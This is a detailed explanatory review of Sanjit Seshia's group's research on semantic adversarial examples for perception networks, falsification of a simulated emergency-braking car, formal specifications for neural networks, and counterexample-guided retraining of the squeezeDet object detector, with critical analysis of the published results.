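# Semantic adversarial examples and counterexample-guided data augmentation in Sanjit Seshia's group

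## Stating what it means for a perception network to fail

Between 2017 and 2020, Sanjit Seshia's group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied how to find and repair the mistakes of perception networks, which are neural networks that identify what is in front of a camera from its images. Seshia works on formal methods, the branch of computer science that tries to prove that systems meet mathematically exact requirements. Tommaso Dreossi, then also at Berkeley, and Somesh Jha, a security researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, collaborated closely on the work. They proposed judging a network's mistakes by their effect on the whole machine, such as a car that brakes by itself. A program searches through realistic scenes for errors that make the machine break a stated requirement, and engineers then retrain the network on images of such scenes. Before the search can start,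 somebody has to write down what counts as a failure, which is surprisingly hard for a network that recognises cars.

### Pixel attacks and formal verification

Since 2013 machine learning researchers have known that tiny changes to an image can make an otherwise accurate network mislabel it. They call the altered image an adversarial example. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, state the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. Let x be an image, written as a long list of pixel values, F the network, δ a change to the pixel values and μ(δ) the size of that change. The attacker wants to

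minimise μ(δ) subject to F(x + δ) ∈ T,

where T is the set of labels that would satisfy the attacker. If any mistake will do, T contains every label except F(x). If a stop sign has to pass for a yield sign, T contains "yield sign" alone.

One well-known attack, the fast gradient sign method, needs a single step. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, a number measuring how wrong the network's answer is. The attack leaves the weights unchanged and shifts every pixel value by a fixed amount ε in the direction that raises the loss: δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x)). A larger ε makes the attack succeed more often but also makes the change easier for people to notice. Training on the altered images as well makes networks more robust, but it doesn't guarantee that they will resist attacks. Dreossi and colleagues noted that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had just broken ten recent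 defences in one paper.

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017), a position paper that first appeared in July 2016, describes formal verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment (roads, weather, other vehicles) and a specification Φ, which states exactly what the system must or must not do. The verifier decides whether S, running in E, satisfies Φ. If the answer is no, it normally returns a counterexample, a recorded run in which the system violates Φ. Some tools also return a proof if the answer is yes. Chip designers use such tools routinely. The paper also counts looser methods, which simulate the system many times to look for violations but don't guarantee finding them all. Most of the group's work on perception uses these looser methods, called falsification. A falsification run that finds no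 violation does not prove that the system satisfies Φ.

It is hard to say what Φ should be for a module that tells people from other objects. The three authors suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead, since "when the problem is too hard, perhaps we should change the problem". A requirement such as "keep a minimum distance from every object while moving" is easy to make exact and doesn't refer to a neural network.

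Much of the difficulty, though, moves into the environment model E. Seshia and his co-authors concede that in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter, and that a model permitting every conceivable behaviour would raise too many false alarms to be useful. Any verdict on such a system therefore holds only for the chosen environment model.

### Two complaints and four proposals

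Seen from formal verification, a pixel attack is an odd test of a car. Dreossi and colleagues made two complaints about it. The changes take no account of the setting in which the network works, and they seldom arise there: a camera on a road meets dusk, rain and badly parked vehicles far more often than a computed pattern of small offsets across a million pixel values. Nor does every misclassification harm the system. A detector that misses a car too far ahead to hit has made an error without consequences, while the same error about a nearby car that strays over the centre line may end in a crash. (The group found both when it tested an emergency braking system.)

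In a later talk, *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, Seshia (2021) also asked about changes that are large when measured in pixels but leave the input equivalent to the original. An attack that minimises μ(δ) avoids such changes by design.

The 2018 version of *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* called arbitrary pixel modifications worth considering for security but gave priority to semantic ones. The 2020 revision by Seshia, Jha and Dreossi went further, arguing that pixel-level robustness is unnecessary where the adversarial inputs lead to no system-level failure, so designers of small devices can spend scarce resources elsewhere. That seems right, but it depends heavily on how E and Φ are defined. If E contains no attacker who can tamper with the camera feed, the analysis will miss whatever such an attacker could do. If Φ covers only collisions, a needless emergency stop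 on a motorway will not count as a failure.

The 2018 paper contains four proposals:

- Search a semantic modification space, in which a change means something like moving a car or dimming the light, before searching the space of raw pixel values.
- Write specifications for the whole system, and check whether an error in the network can lead to a violation of them.
- Use those specifications and the counterexamples to train and retrain the network.
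- Use the confidence level that a network attaches to its label, both in the design of the surrounding system and to steer the analysis towards the more egregious errors.

By 2020 the last two had changed. Confidence had become one ingredient of a "semantic loss function" for training, and adding counterexamples to the training data had become a separate proposal. The revised version also defines the search more precisely. Given the network C inside S and a set Δ of semantic changes, the task is to find a δ in Δ such that C mislabels x + δ and this error makes S, running in E, violate Φ. Restricting the changes to Δ addresses the complaint about realism, and requiring a violation of Φ addresses the complaint about harm. The plus sign is left over from pixel attacks, since a semantic change such as moving a car isn't made by adding a fixed list of numbers to an image.

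### Properties one can write down

Nobody knows how to write a formula that is true of exactly those arrays of pixels that show a car. "How do you specify 'a car'?" Seshia asked on one of the 2021 slides. Engineers normally let a collection of labelled photographs do the job, but the labels settle the right answer only for the photographs in the collection. This is the problem at the centre of a 2018 survey by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*. For the vehicle as a whole, by contrast, they could write the requirement in one line:

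G [AV moving ⇒ dist(x_AV, x_env) > d]

The formula is in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for requirements on quantities that change over time. G means "at every moment", x_AV and x_env are the positions of the autonomous vehicle (AV) and an obstacle, and d is the smallest safe distance.

A requirement on the car does not by itself give a requirement on the network. The group could use the formula to work out which images deserve scrutiny, but Seshia and colleagues state in the survey that this guides the search for counterexamples and does not specify the network. They therefore also collected the properties that researchers had stated for networks alone. The table lists the main ones, where f is the network, β is a bound on the size of a change and Δ is the set of allowed changes.

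| Property | Formula | Example | Runs needed to show a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | For one fixed x and all δ: [μ(δ) < β and δ ∈ Δ] ⇒ f(x + δ) ∉ T | No change smaller than β turns this photograph of a stop sign into a "yield sign" | One |
| Global robustness | For all x₁, x₂: [μ(x₁ − x₂) < β and (x₁ − x₂) ∈ Δ] ⇒ f(x₁) ≈ f(x₂) | Any two nearly identical photographs get similar outputs | Two |
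| Input-output relation | For all x, with y = f(x): P(x) ⇒ Q(x, y) | If x is a list of numbers, y is the same list in ascending order | One |
| Semantic invariance | For all x₁, x₂ in the same class Xᵢ: f(x₁) = f(x₂) | The answer "car" survives when the car shifts or grows within the picture | Two |
| Monotonicity | For all x₁, x₂: x₁ ⪯ x₂ ⇒ f(x₁) ⪯ f(x₂) | If A earns more than B, all else equal, and B gets the loan, A gets it too | Two |
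| Fairness, as demographic parity | Pr(f(x) = "approve") is the same for every value of a sensitive attribute | Men and women get loans at the same rate | Many, compared statistically |

Program verification commonly uses input-output relations, which require the output to satisfy Q whenever the input satisfies P. These suit a network that sorts lists. For a car detector, P would have to be "x shows a car", which nobody can write as a formula. Semantic invariance partly avoids this problem because it requires knowing only that two pictures show the same thing, not what that thing is. Someone still has to define the classes Xᵢ for each application.

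Global robustness is too strong to be useful if ≈ means "the same label" and Δ allows small changes in every direction. A chain of small changes can turn any picture into any other, passing through many meaningless images, and the formula requires the label to stay the same at each step. Only a network that gives every picture the same label satisfies it. A usable version has to restrict the inputs or let ≈ allow small differences between outputs.

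Fairness has several forms besides the one in the table. Individual fairness requires similar outputs for similar people, so it has the same form as robustness but uses a different notion of similarity. Counterfactual fairness requires that the decision about a person would have been the same had a protected attribute of that person been different, and it needs a causal model to determine what else would have changed. The survey also covers assumptions about the input distribution, coverage criteria for testing, requirements on behavior over time for networks with memory, and properties of the training algorithm.

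The last column of the table reflects a distinction from the theory of verification. A trace is the record of one run, and a trace property is a set of acceptable traces, so a single trace can show that a system violates it. The distance requirement is a trace property because one simulated run in which the car comes too close is a violation. Local robustness is too, because the original image and its label are fixed in advance and each altered image can fail by itself. A hyperproperty concerns sets of traces. Monotonicity is an example, since testing it in a loan network requires comparing the decisions for two related applicants. Seshia and colleagues point out that two runs are enough to show a violation of global robustness, semantic invariance or monotonicity, which in theory makes these properties little harder to verify or test than ordinary safety requirements. Demographic parity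 and average-case robustness are probabilistic, so two runs cannot show whether a network satisfies them.

### Semantic robustness

To connect the requirement on the car with a property of the network, the survey introduces semantic robustness. Its authors start from a semantic feature space, the space of meaningful scene settings such as the position of each vehicle, the shape of the road or the light. A renderer R turns a point s of this space into an image x = R(s). The network is semantically robust if, for all s, s′, x and x′,

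[s ≈ₛ s′ and R(s) = x and R(s′) = x′] ⇒ f(x) ≈ f(x′).

In words, similar scenes must get similar outputs once the renderer has turned them into images.

As an invented example, suppose that scene s has a car 20 metres ahead in full daylight, and that scene s′ is the same except that the light is a little weaker. We agree to call the two scenes similar. An image of 1000 by 600 pixels in three colours consists of 1.8 million numbers between 0 and 255. If the weaker light lowers each number by 20, the Euclidean distance between the two images is 20 × √1,800,000 ≈ 26,800. A pixel attack that shifts every number by one level changes the image by a distance of only about 1,340. A network could pass a pixel-robustness test with a bound of 1,340 and still output "car" for s and "no car" for s′, which violates semantic robustness. Conversely, an image altered pixel by pixel cannot show a violation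 of semantic robustness unless some scene s′ renders to it.

Semantic robustness does not require correct answers, so a network that misses the car in both scenes satisfies the definition. But whoever sets up a rendered scene knows whether it contains a car, so the group could look for misclassifications without defining "car" in pixels. This works only for images whose underlying scene is known. Semantic robustness also does not account for harm. It treats a pair of scenes with the car half a kilometre away the same as a pair with the car 20 metres away, and only Φ can distinguish the two pairs.

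The definition leaves two parts unspecified, one of which is the similarity relation ≈ₛ. Seshia and colleagues note that a suitable norm and bound might define it, but they keep the symbol abstract because so little was known about semantic feature spaces. A simple bound on distance would bring back the problem described above. For example, a car might recede in half-metre steps, with each pair of neighbouring scenes counted as similar. If similar outputs must carry the same label, the network must keep answering "car" even after the car has shrunk to less than a pixel.

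The formula also puts no condition on the renderer, R. The survey treats R as a function with one image per scene and mentions only in passing that it may take further parameters. A real camera can produce many images of one scene, and a drawing program may leave artefacts that no camera produces. How well a failure on R(s) predicts a failure on the road therefore depends on R. In his 2021 talk, Seshia says that the standard attack algorithms carry over to the semantic feature space provided R is differentiable, so that a program can compute how the image responds to a small change in the scene.

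In April 2018, the month the first *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* appeared online, *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) used the word "semantic" differently. It applied the term in its title to images whose colours are shifted so that people still see the same object but the network changes its label. Hosseini and Poovendran shifted the hue and saturation of all pixels by common amounts, left brightness unchanged, and tried up to 1,000 random shifts per image. The accuracy of VGG16, a standard image classifier, fell from 93.6% on ordinary test images to 5.7% on the altered ones. A network that other researchers had hardened against small pixel changes fell from 87.3% to 8.4%, which is good evidence that robustness to such changes does not carry over to large but harmless-looking ones. But the method has no scene space or renderer, and the classifier is not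 part of a larger system whose requirement a wrong label might violate.

The following year, *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh et al., 2019) described pixel attacks and semantic search in one framework. The network is the system S, the adversary is the environment E, and robustness is the specification. Given an input x, the adversary looks for an x* that belongs to a set of admissible inputs, satisfies a condition on its distance from x, and produces the behaviour the adversary wants. In the original pixel attack of 2013, x* must have valid pixel values, be a small Euclidean distance from x, and receive a chosen wrong label.

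In the group's own method, Dreossi and colleagues define the admissible images, the wanted behaviour and the distance differently. An admissible image is one that the renderer can produce from some scene s*. The wanted behaviour is that the complete system, including the network, violates its specification when it runs from s*. Distance is measured between counterexamples, rather than between a new image and an old one, because the aim is a varied collection of failures. The printed formula doesn't quite match this aim, because it sets an upper limit on the distance between two counterexamples and lets the adversary raise that limit, which doesn't force them to differ. A lower limit would express the stated aim.

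## Finding the classifier errors that make a braking system crash

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017; extended journal version in print 2019) applies these ideas to a simulated car with emergency braking. The car drives towards a stationary one. Within 30 metres, radar measures the distance between them. Beyond that, the system depends on a camera and an image classifier, which outputs "car" or "no car". If it outputs "car", the system enters a warning mode in which the driver should brake. If the driver does nothing, the system slows the car itself, and once it calculates that a crash is unavoidable, it brakes fully to soften the impact.

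Each simulated run starts at a speed between 0 and 40 mph and a distance between 0 and 60 metres. A computer can search those two ranges quickly, but it can't search every picture the camera could take. A picture of 1000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million colour values, so there are 256^(1000×600×3) possible pictures, a number with more than 4.3 million digits. Nearly all of these pictures are noise that a camera would never record on a road.

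### Scoring a run

The specification is the signal temporal logic formula G(¬(dist(t) ≤ 0)), which requires the distance to the car ahead to stay above zero at every moment. A plain true or false would give a search little to go on, since every safe run would look equally good. STL therefore also assigns each run a robustness value ρ. The comparison dist > 0 scores dist itself, "not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, and G takes the smallest score over the run. For this formula the result is simply

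ρ = the minimum of dist(t) over the whole run.

If the distance falls from 40 metres to 3 and the car stops there, ρ is 3. If it falls to −2, because the simulated car has driven through the obstacle, ρ is −2 and the run is a counterexample. (The paper's printed definition gives comparisons the opposite sign, which would make ρ negative for safe runs, but the reported results follow the convention used here.) Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, describe the value as how much one could disturb a run before it broke the specification. Falsification then means minimising ρ, and Breach, a program Donzé had written earlier, searches for starting conditions that push it below zero.

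### Narrowing the search

The group's main idea was to find out where the classifier matters before looking at any pictures. One round of the algorithm has five steps:

1. Replace the classifier with a perfect one and compute the starting speeds and distances from which the car is safe. Call this set U⁺.
2. Replace it with a classifier that is always wrong and compute the safe set again. Call this U⁻.
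3. Subtract. The region of uncertainty is U⁺ \ U⁻, the starts that are safe with perfect perception and unsafe with perception that is always wrong.
4. Generate pictures that belong to this region and record those that the real classifier gets wrong.
5. Run the complete model, with the real classifier, on the recorded cases and keep those in which the car crashes.

The program doesn't need to test pictures for starting conditions outside the region. From some of them the car crashes even with perfect perception, so the classifier isn't at fault, and from others it stops in time even if the camera never reports anything. Steps 1 and 2 involve only speed and distance, and step 4 involves only the classifier, so the program leaves the slow work of combining them until step 5. If step 5 finds no crash, the program can shrink the region and start another round. It stops when it finds a crash or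 runs out of computing time.

### Three settings in place of 1.8 million pixel values

For step 4, Dreossi and colleagues used a semantic feature space with three dimensions, each running from 0 to 1: the lateral position of the car ahead, its distance from the camera and the brightness of the picture. The point (0, 0, 0) renders to a dark picture with a nearby car on the left of a two-lane desert road, and (1, 1, 1) renders to a bright picture with a distant car on the right.

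Random points in such a cube leave gaps and clumps, so the study used low-discrepancy sampling. The discrepancy of a set of points is the largest difference, over all boxes inside the cube, between the share of points in a box and the box's share of the volume. The Halton sequence is one way to keep it low. Its sixth value for lateral position comes from writing 6 in base 2 as 110, reversing the digits to 011 and putting them after the point, which gives 0.011 in base 2, or 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.375. Distance uses base 3 and brightness base 5, so that the three coordinates don't vary together.

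| Scene | Lateral position (base 2) | Distance (base 3) | Brightness (base 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.667 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.111 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.444 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 0.778 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.375 | 0.222 | 0.24 |

Each new point lands in one of the larger gaps, so the user can stop at any time and still have fairly even coverage. A grid doesn't allow this because the user has to choose its spacing in advance. The group used the Halton sequence on a second simulated car, which had to stop for cows. For the braking study, the group used a related method, the lattice sequence, which steps through the cube by irrational amounts.

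The group rendered scenes at 1,000 lattice points and ran two image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, on the pictures. It then interpolated linearly between the results to get a quick-to-compute approximation of each classifier that takes the three scene settings as input. The general algorithm repeats this process, adding points until the approximation agrees with the classifier often enough on new scenes. The loop is not guaranteed to end, but in the group's experience it always did.

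The approximation disagreed with AlexNet on 8.67% of 300 random test scenes and with Inception-v3 on 17.33%. It is accurate enough to suggest where to look for errors, but each predicted error still needs checking on the real classifier. The resulting map showed that AlexNet usually recognised a car in either lane but often missed one in the middle of the road, perhaps because its training photographs contained few such views. Inception-v3 made fewer mistakes, one of which was an isolated miss at the point (0.1933, 0.0244, 0.4589).

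### Which errors caused a crash

A starting speed of 25 mph and distance of 40 metres lay in the region of uncertainty. According to the map, AlexNet would miss a car at that distance if it stood near the middle of a dim picture, so the group ran the full model with the scene (0.5, 0.2, 0.2). The run ended in a crash, with a robustness value of −24.60. The table lists this run and the others the study reports for AlexNet.

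| Starting speed and distance | AlexNet's output | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph, 40 m | no car | −24.60 |
| 27 mph, 45 m | no car | −23.86 |
| 31 mph, 56 m | no car | −24.38 |
| 27 mph, 45 m, car ahead moved to the right | car | 9.09 |
| 31 mph, 56 m, car ahead moved to the left | car | 12.41 |
| 24 mph, 35 m | no car | 7.40 |
| 25 mph, 45 m | no car | 7.67 |
| 28 mph, 50 m | no car | 9.93 |

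The two runs with the car moved sideways are the best evidence that the classifier caused the crashes. Speed, distance and brightness stayed the same, and changing only the lateral position was enough for AlexNet to recognise the car. The last three rows are misses that did no harm.

The isolated Inception-v3 error did not change the outcome because it corresponds to a distance of 4.88 metres, where the system uses radar and ignores the classifier. From that distance, the car crashes at any starting speed from 4 to 40 mph, even with perfect perception.

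The crashes depend as much on the braking controller as on AlexNet. At 25 mph a car covers 11.2 metres per second, and stopping within the radar's 30-metre range takes a deceleration of only about 2.1 m/s², roughly a quarter of what hard braking achieves on a dry road. A controller that braked firmly as soon as the radar detected the obstacle should avoid a crash at this speed even if the camera failed completely. The published values don't explain why this one crashed.

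They also contain no near misses, because every run either stops more than 7 metres short or ends near −24. If the two runs from 45 metres with "no car" used the same picture, an extra 2 mph was enough to change the first outcome into the second. A search guided by the robustness value works best when the value falls gradually towards zero, so a jump like this makes the search harder. Elimelech and colleagues note that optimisers that learn a model of this value can do much worse when it isn't smooth.

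### What the method takes for granted

Dreossi and colleagues matched scenes to states of the car by hand. The paired values in the paper imply that distance in metres is 200 times the scene's distance setting (0.2 for 40 metres, 0.0244 for 4.88). If the renderer draws a car at setting 0.2 as large as a real camera would show it at 30 metres, the study has tested the wrong picture for a start at 40 metres, and the algorithm would not detect the error. They point out that a simulator can match scenes to states automatically, since it places the car and draws the picture from the same data. The rule also made the sampling inefficient. The relevant camera distances, 30 to 60 metres, correspond to settings from 0.15 to 0.30, which contain only about 150 of 1,000 evenly spread points.

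The method also assumes that perception that is always wrong is the worst case. The study doesn't test this, so the rest of this paragraph is analysis. The assumption holds if an additional detection can only make the car brake earlier or harder, but it can fail if the controller has a memory. For example, a controller might brake after tracking an obstacle for half a second and restart its clock whenever the camera and radar begin to disagree. If the camera never reports the obstacle, the disagreement begins once, at 30 metres, and braking starts half a second later. If the camera's output flickers often enough, the clock keeps restarting and the car never brakes. This starting condition would be safe in both step 1 and step 2, so the algorithm would leave it out of the region of uncertainty and never examine its images.

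Other simulations show that the timing of errors matters, though none of them compares flickering with permanent blindness. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), a car ahead that briefly vanished from perception counted as a new object when it reappeared, which delayed braking compared with normal perception. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports that the length of the gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate. In an example from *The missing link* (2021), a tracker kept following a stopped car through short gaps, so it took about 14 missed frames in a row, at ten frames a second, to interrupt braking for dangerously long.

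The algorithm also works without step 2, which avoids the assumption but makes all of U⁺ the region of uncertainty. The search then has to cover a larger region. To catch flickering, it would also have to try sequences of pictures, whereas the braking study describes one picture for each start.

### From falsification to proof

Even with a correct region of uncertainty, finding no crash would not prove the system safe. According to Dreossi and colleagues, a proof would require a verifier that can prove safety for the two simplified systems, with perfect and with always-wrong perception, and a systematic way of refining the analysis until it covers the whole region of uncertainty. The second requirement is the hard one, since a thousand sample points don't cover a continuous space of scenes. The worst-case assumption would also matter more in a proof, because a mistake in it could lead to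 a false guarantee, whereas in a search it means that some crashes go unnoticed.

Seshia later worked on a weaker guarantee, which bounds the probability of failure. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that splits a system into components and gives each one a contract stating how it will behave if certain assumptions hold. The evidence for a contract can be a proof checked by the program Lean, a set of simulations, or an assumption that the user states openly. The tool combines these into a lower bound on the probability that the whole system meets its specification, with a confidence level for that bound.

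Their first example is again a braking car, which uses the median of the distance readings from a radar, a laser sensor and a camera. The example assumes that the manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy when the car ahead is wide enough and the laser's when there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, at least two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is also accurate, whatever the camera reports. This proof covers 35% of the scenes, so all the testing time can go to the other 65%. After eight hours of simulation, the tool guaranteed with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its minimum distance in at least 94.59% of cases. Testing the whole system for the same time guaranteed only 91.55%. Combining proofs with tests also gave a stronger guarantee than testing the whole system in the second example, a drone.

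These guarantees hold only for the simulated systems and under the stated assumptions. One assumption in the braking example is that full braking slows the car as expected at least 99% of the time. The tool adds up the components' failure probabilities, so more testing could not raise the result above 99%. More importantly for perception, the simulated camera reports the true distance plus a little random noise and contains no neural network. Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

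*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), from a Stanford group, includes images in its proof about a braking car. The car starts up to 60 metres from an obstacle at up to 30 metres per second (67 mph). A neural network replaces the camera and generates a 32-by-32-pixel image from the car's state and a few other inputs that vary the image's appearance. Software can then bound all the images this network can produce in a given state, the resulting braking commands, and the car's possible positions one step later.

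The group divided the starting conditions into 10,000 cells. With greyscale images, it proved 6,536 cells safe and found a crash in each of the other 3,464. An earlier method, from *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024), had left 38% of the cells undecided. Most of the crashes have little to do with perception. The simulated car can slow by at most 7.93 m/s², and a short calculation shows that in about 32% of the starting conditions, even full braking from the first moment would be too late. The Berkeley algorithm would filter out these starting conditions in step 1.

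The Stanford analysis doesn't need the assumption about always-wrong perception. The inputs that vary the picture may change at every step, 20 times a second, so the proof also covers flickering, as long as the generator can produce the images that cause it. That is doubtful for the greyscale generator, whose images scored 0.449 against frames from a driving simulator on a standard scale of structural similarity, where 1 means identical. A better generator for colour images scored 0.823, but Akinwande and colleagues had settled only about 82% of the cells with it and had yet to analyse nearly all of the rest. They state that their guarantees hold for the generator and that no formal result connects it to a real camera.

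In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025), Geng, Waite and colleagues do not use an image generator in their proofs. They measure a perception network's errors on simulated runs, derive limits that should hold throughout at least 95% of new runs, and calculate where the vehicle can go if the network's errors stay within those limits. They tested the method on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. With the settings that gave the tightest prediction of the car's path, the limits held in 95.2% of 2,000 new runs. The 95% figure applies only to runs drawn in the same way as the measured ones, so it doesn't cover kinds of scene that were missing from them.

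## Retraining an object detector on images it gets wrong

The braking study produced a list of scenes that a classifier gets wrong. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, used such lists to retrain squeezeDet, a small neural network that draws a box around each car in a picture. They tested the network without brakes or a controller, so any wrong answer about a picture counts as a failure.

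### The loop

One round has five steps:

1. A sampler picks a point in a semantic feature space with 14 dimensions. Ten are numbers: the sideways position and distance of up to three cars, and the brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour of the picture. The other four determine the background and the cars.
2. The renderer pastes pictures of cars onto a picture of a road, using a library of 35 roads and 36 cars. For each road, a person has marked the area where cars may stand and how large they look at its near and far edges. Because the program places the cars, it knows the correct boxes.
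3. squeezeDet draws its boxes. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is more than half of the area the two cover together. Precision is the share of drawn boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of cars found.
4. If precision or recall is below 0.75, the program keeps the picture as a semantic counterexample and records its scene settings in an error table.
5. Once the program has enough counterexamples, it adds them to the training set and retrains the network.

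A picture has at most three cars, with one box per car, so missing one is always a failure because recall is then at most 2/3. One spurious box is a failure in a picture with one or two cars. If squeezeDet finds all the cars in a three-car picture and adds one spurious box, precision is exactly 0.75 and the program discards the picture.

The loop comes from two techniques in formal methods. Edmund Clarke, Somesh Jha and three colleagues introduced counterexample-guided abstraction refinement in 2000. A verifier checks a simplified model that allows every behaviour of the real system and some others. If it finds a violation that the real system can't produce, it uses that false alarm to choose which detail to put back into the model, then checks again. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis applies a similar idea to writing programs. A synthesiser proposes a program that works on a short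 list of inputs, a verifier looks for an input on which the program fails, and that input is added to the list.

Dreossi and colleagues describe their method as inductive synthesis, with the network as the program being synthesised. The analogy is loose, because a synthesiser returns a program that is correct on every example it is given, while training only makes the network less likely to make errors on the images it is trained on.

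### What one round achieved

The group generated 1,500 training pictures and 750 test pictures from random scenes. It trained every network for 65 epochs, or passes through the training set, and reported averages over five repetitions. SqueezeDet reached a precision and recall of about 0.98 on the ordinary test set, but only 0.62 precision and 0.74 recall on randomly sampled counterexamples.

SqueezeDet was certain to score low on these pictures, because the search keeps only those it fails on. The score measures how bad the failures are, not how common they are. In a separate run, 10,000 random tries produced 103 failures, or about 1%. The ordinary test scores suggest a higher rate. If the random counterexamples are typical failures, the rate would have to be about 4% to explain the shortfall in precision and about 6% to explain the shortfall in recall. The published results don't explain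 why these estimates are higher than the 1% found in the random run.

For the main comparison, the group collected 1,500 counterexamples with each of four sampling methods, added half of them to the training set and kept the other half for testing. Cross-entropy sampling, one of the four, shifts its search towards regions where it has already found failures. The group also tried standard augmentation by cropping, flipping and blurring half of the original training pictures. The table gives the mean gain, in percentage points, across five sets of test counterexamples, one from each sampling method and one mixed.

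| Added pictures | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 4.91 | 4.46 |
| Counterexamples, random | 14.43 | 14.56 |
| Counterexamples, Halton | 16.05 | 14.57 |
| Counterexamples, cross-entropy | 16.11 | 6.18 |
| Counterexamples, random but at least a set distance apart | 14.95 | 14.26 |

The mean recall gain of 14.57 points for Halton sampling is probably an error, since the individual test scores give 13.3. By that figure, Halton sampling beat plain random sampling on precision but not on recall. It also took 92 seconds on average to find a counterexample, compared with 30 for random sampling. Cross-entropy sampling did poorly on recall, perhaps because its pictures were too alike. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), whose toolkit *VERIFAI* includes the same loop, recommend samplers that ignore earlier results when the user wants variety.

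All the counterexample methods clearly beat standard augmentation, but the experiment doesn't show why. Standard augmentation only alters existing scenes, so the advantage could come from adding new scenes to the training set or from choosing ones the network gets wrong. To separate these effects, the group would have had to train a network on 750 new random scenes that weren't filtered for errors, but it did not run this control.

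The choice of test pictures also inflates the gains. The search picked them because the original network failed on them. A network with different weights makes somewhat different mistakes, so it would probably score better on these pictures even if it were no better overall. Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) observed a similar effect in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*. Their classifier got pictures wrong when they were added to its training set, but it had made fewer errors on those same pictures earlier in training, before it had trained on them.

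Still, filtering probably helped, because at a failure rate between 1% and 6%, 750 unfiltered scenes would have contained only about 8 to 46 failures. It is unclear how much filtering would help on a real road, because Dreossi and colleagues used only synthetic pictures, with training and test data from the same source, and left real photographs to future work.

### Repeating the loop

The group then ran three rounds with random sampling. In each round, it tried adding counterexamples equal to 8, 17, 35 or 50% of the original training set, then searched for new images that the best resulting network got wrong. The table shows precision and recall for the best network from each round.

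| Network | Ordinary test set | Failures of the original | Failures after round 1 | Failures after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.985, 0.984 | 0.696, 0.798 | | |
| Round 1 | 0.988, 0.991 | 0.820, 0.922 | 0.592, 0.841 | |
| Round 2 | 0.990, 0.994 | 0.865, 0.934 | 0.822, 0.919 | 0.531, 0.702 |
| Round 3 | 0.997, 0.997 | 0.838, 0.912 | 0.810, 0.904 | 0.879, 0.947 |

The first column is the most trustworthy because nobody chose its pictures for their difficulty. Retraining removed most of squeezeDet's remaining errors on ordinary scenes, but there was again no control retrained on the same number of unfiltered pictures.

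Finding the counterexamples took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third. The group stopped a fourth search after more than 50 hours. Dreossi and colleagues call the growing search time an "informal, empirical measure of increasing assurance".

Search time gives some indication of the failure rate. If every search aimed for the same number of failures and every try took equally long, the two would be inversely proportional. The failure rate would then have fallen to about 43% of its original value after one round, 23% after two and less than 12% after three. The number of failures per try would give the same information, but would not depend on the computer's speed and would allow a confidence interval. Either measure applies only to scenes that the same sampler draws from the same library of roads and cars. The failures that remained after two rounds were no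 milder than the first ones, as the last column shows.

### Error tables

Each row of an error table is a counterexample, and each column is a feature of its scene. Some columns hold the sampled settings, such as brightness, and others hold descriptions that the user supplies, such as the colour of a car or the type of road. Dreossi and colleagues use the table to explain failures and to guide the sampler towards more of them.

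For features without a natural order, they looked for the most common combinations. Among 500 counterexamples, 13 showed a forest road with one white car seen from behind and the other cars facing the camera. They concluded that squeezeDet doesn't detect white cars driving away on forest roads. The count alone doesn't support this, because it excludes images with the same combination that squeezeDet handled correctly.

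For numerical settings, they compute the first principal component, the direction in which the failures spread out most. This component gives each setting a weight. They take a small weight to mean that the network is sensitive to the setting, and a large weight to mean that it fails whatever the setting's value, presumably because failures confined to a narrow range of brightness, for example, must have something to do with brightness.

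*Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* applies this rule inconsistently. In the analysis of the 500 counterexamples, the sideways position of the first car had a weight of 0.74, brightness 0.45 and contrast 0.44. The paper concludes from these high weights that the network was *not* robust to changes in the three settings, and that the sampler should vary them first. In a later analysis, the weights were 0.77 for sideways position, 0.44 for brightness, 0.33 for contrast and 0.28 for sharpness. This time the paper follows the rule and concludes that the network was more sensitive to changes in the image than to the arrangement of the cars. So two similar sets of weights led to opposite conclusions. The preprint and the conference version have the same wording.

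A table of failures can't show which reading is right, because a setting that has no effect will still vary widely among the failures when the sampler varies it widely among all scenes. The failures have to be compared with pictures that the network got right. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026) proposes a way to make this comparison by varying the scene factors in a planned pattern, called a fractional factorial design, so that a small set of pictures is enough to estimate how each factor changes the error rate.

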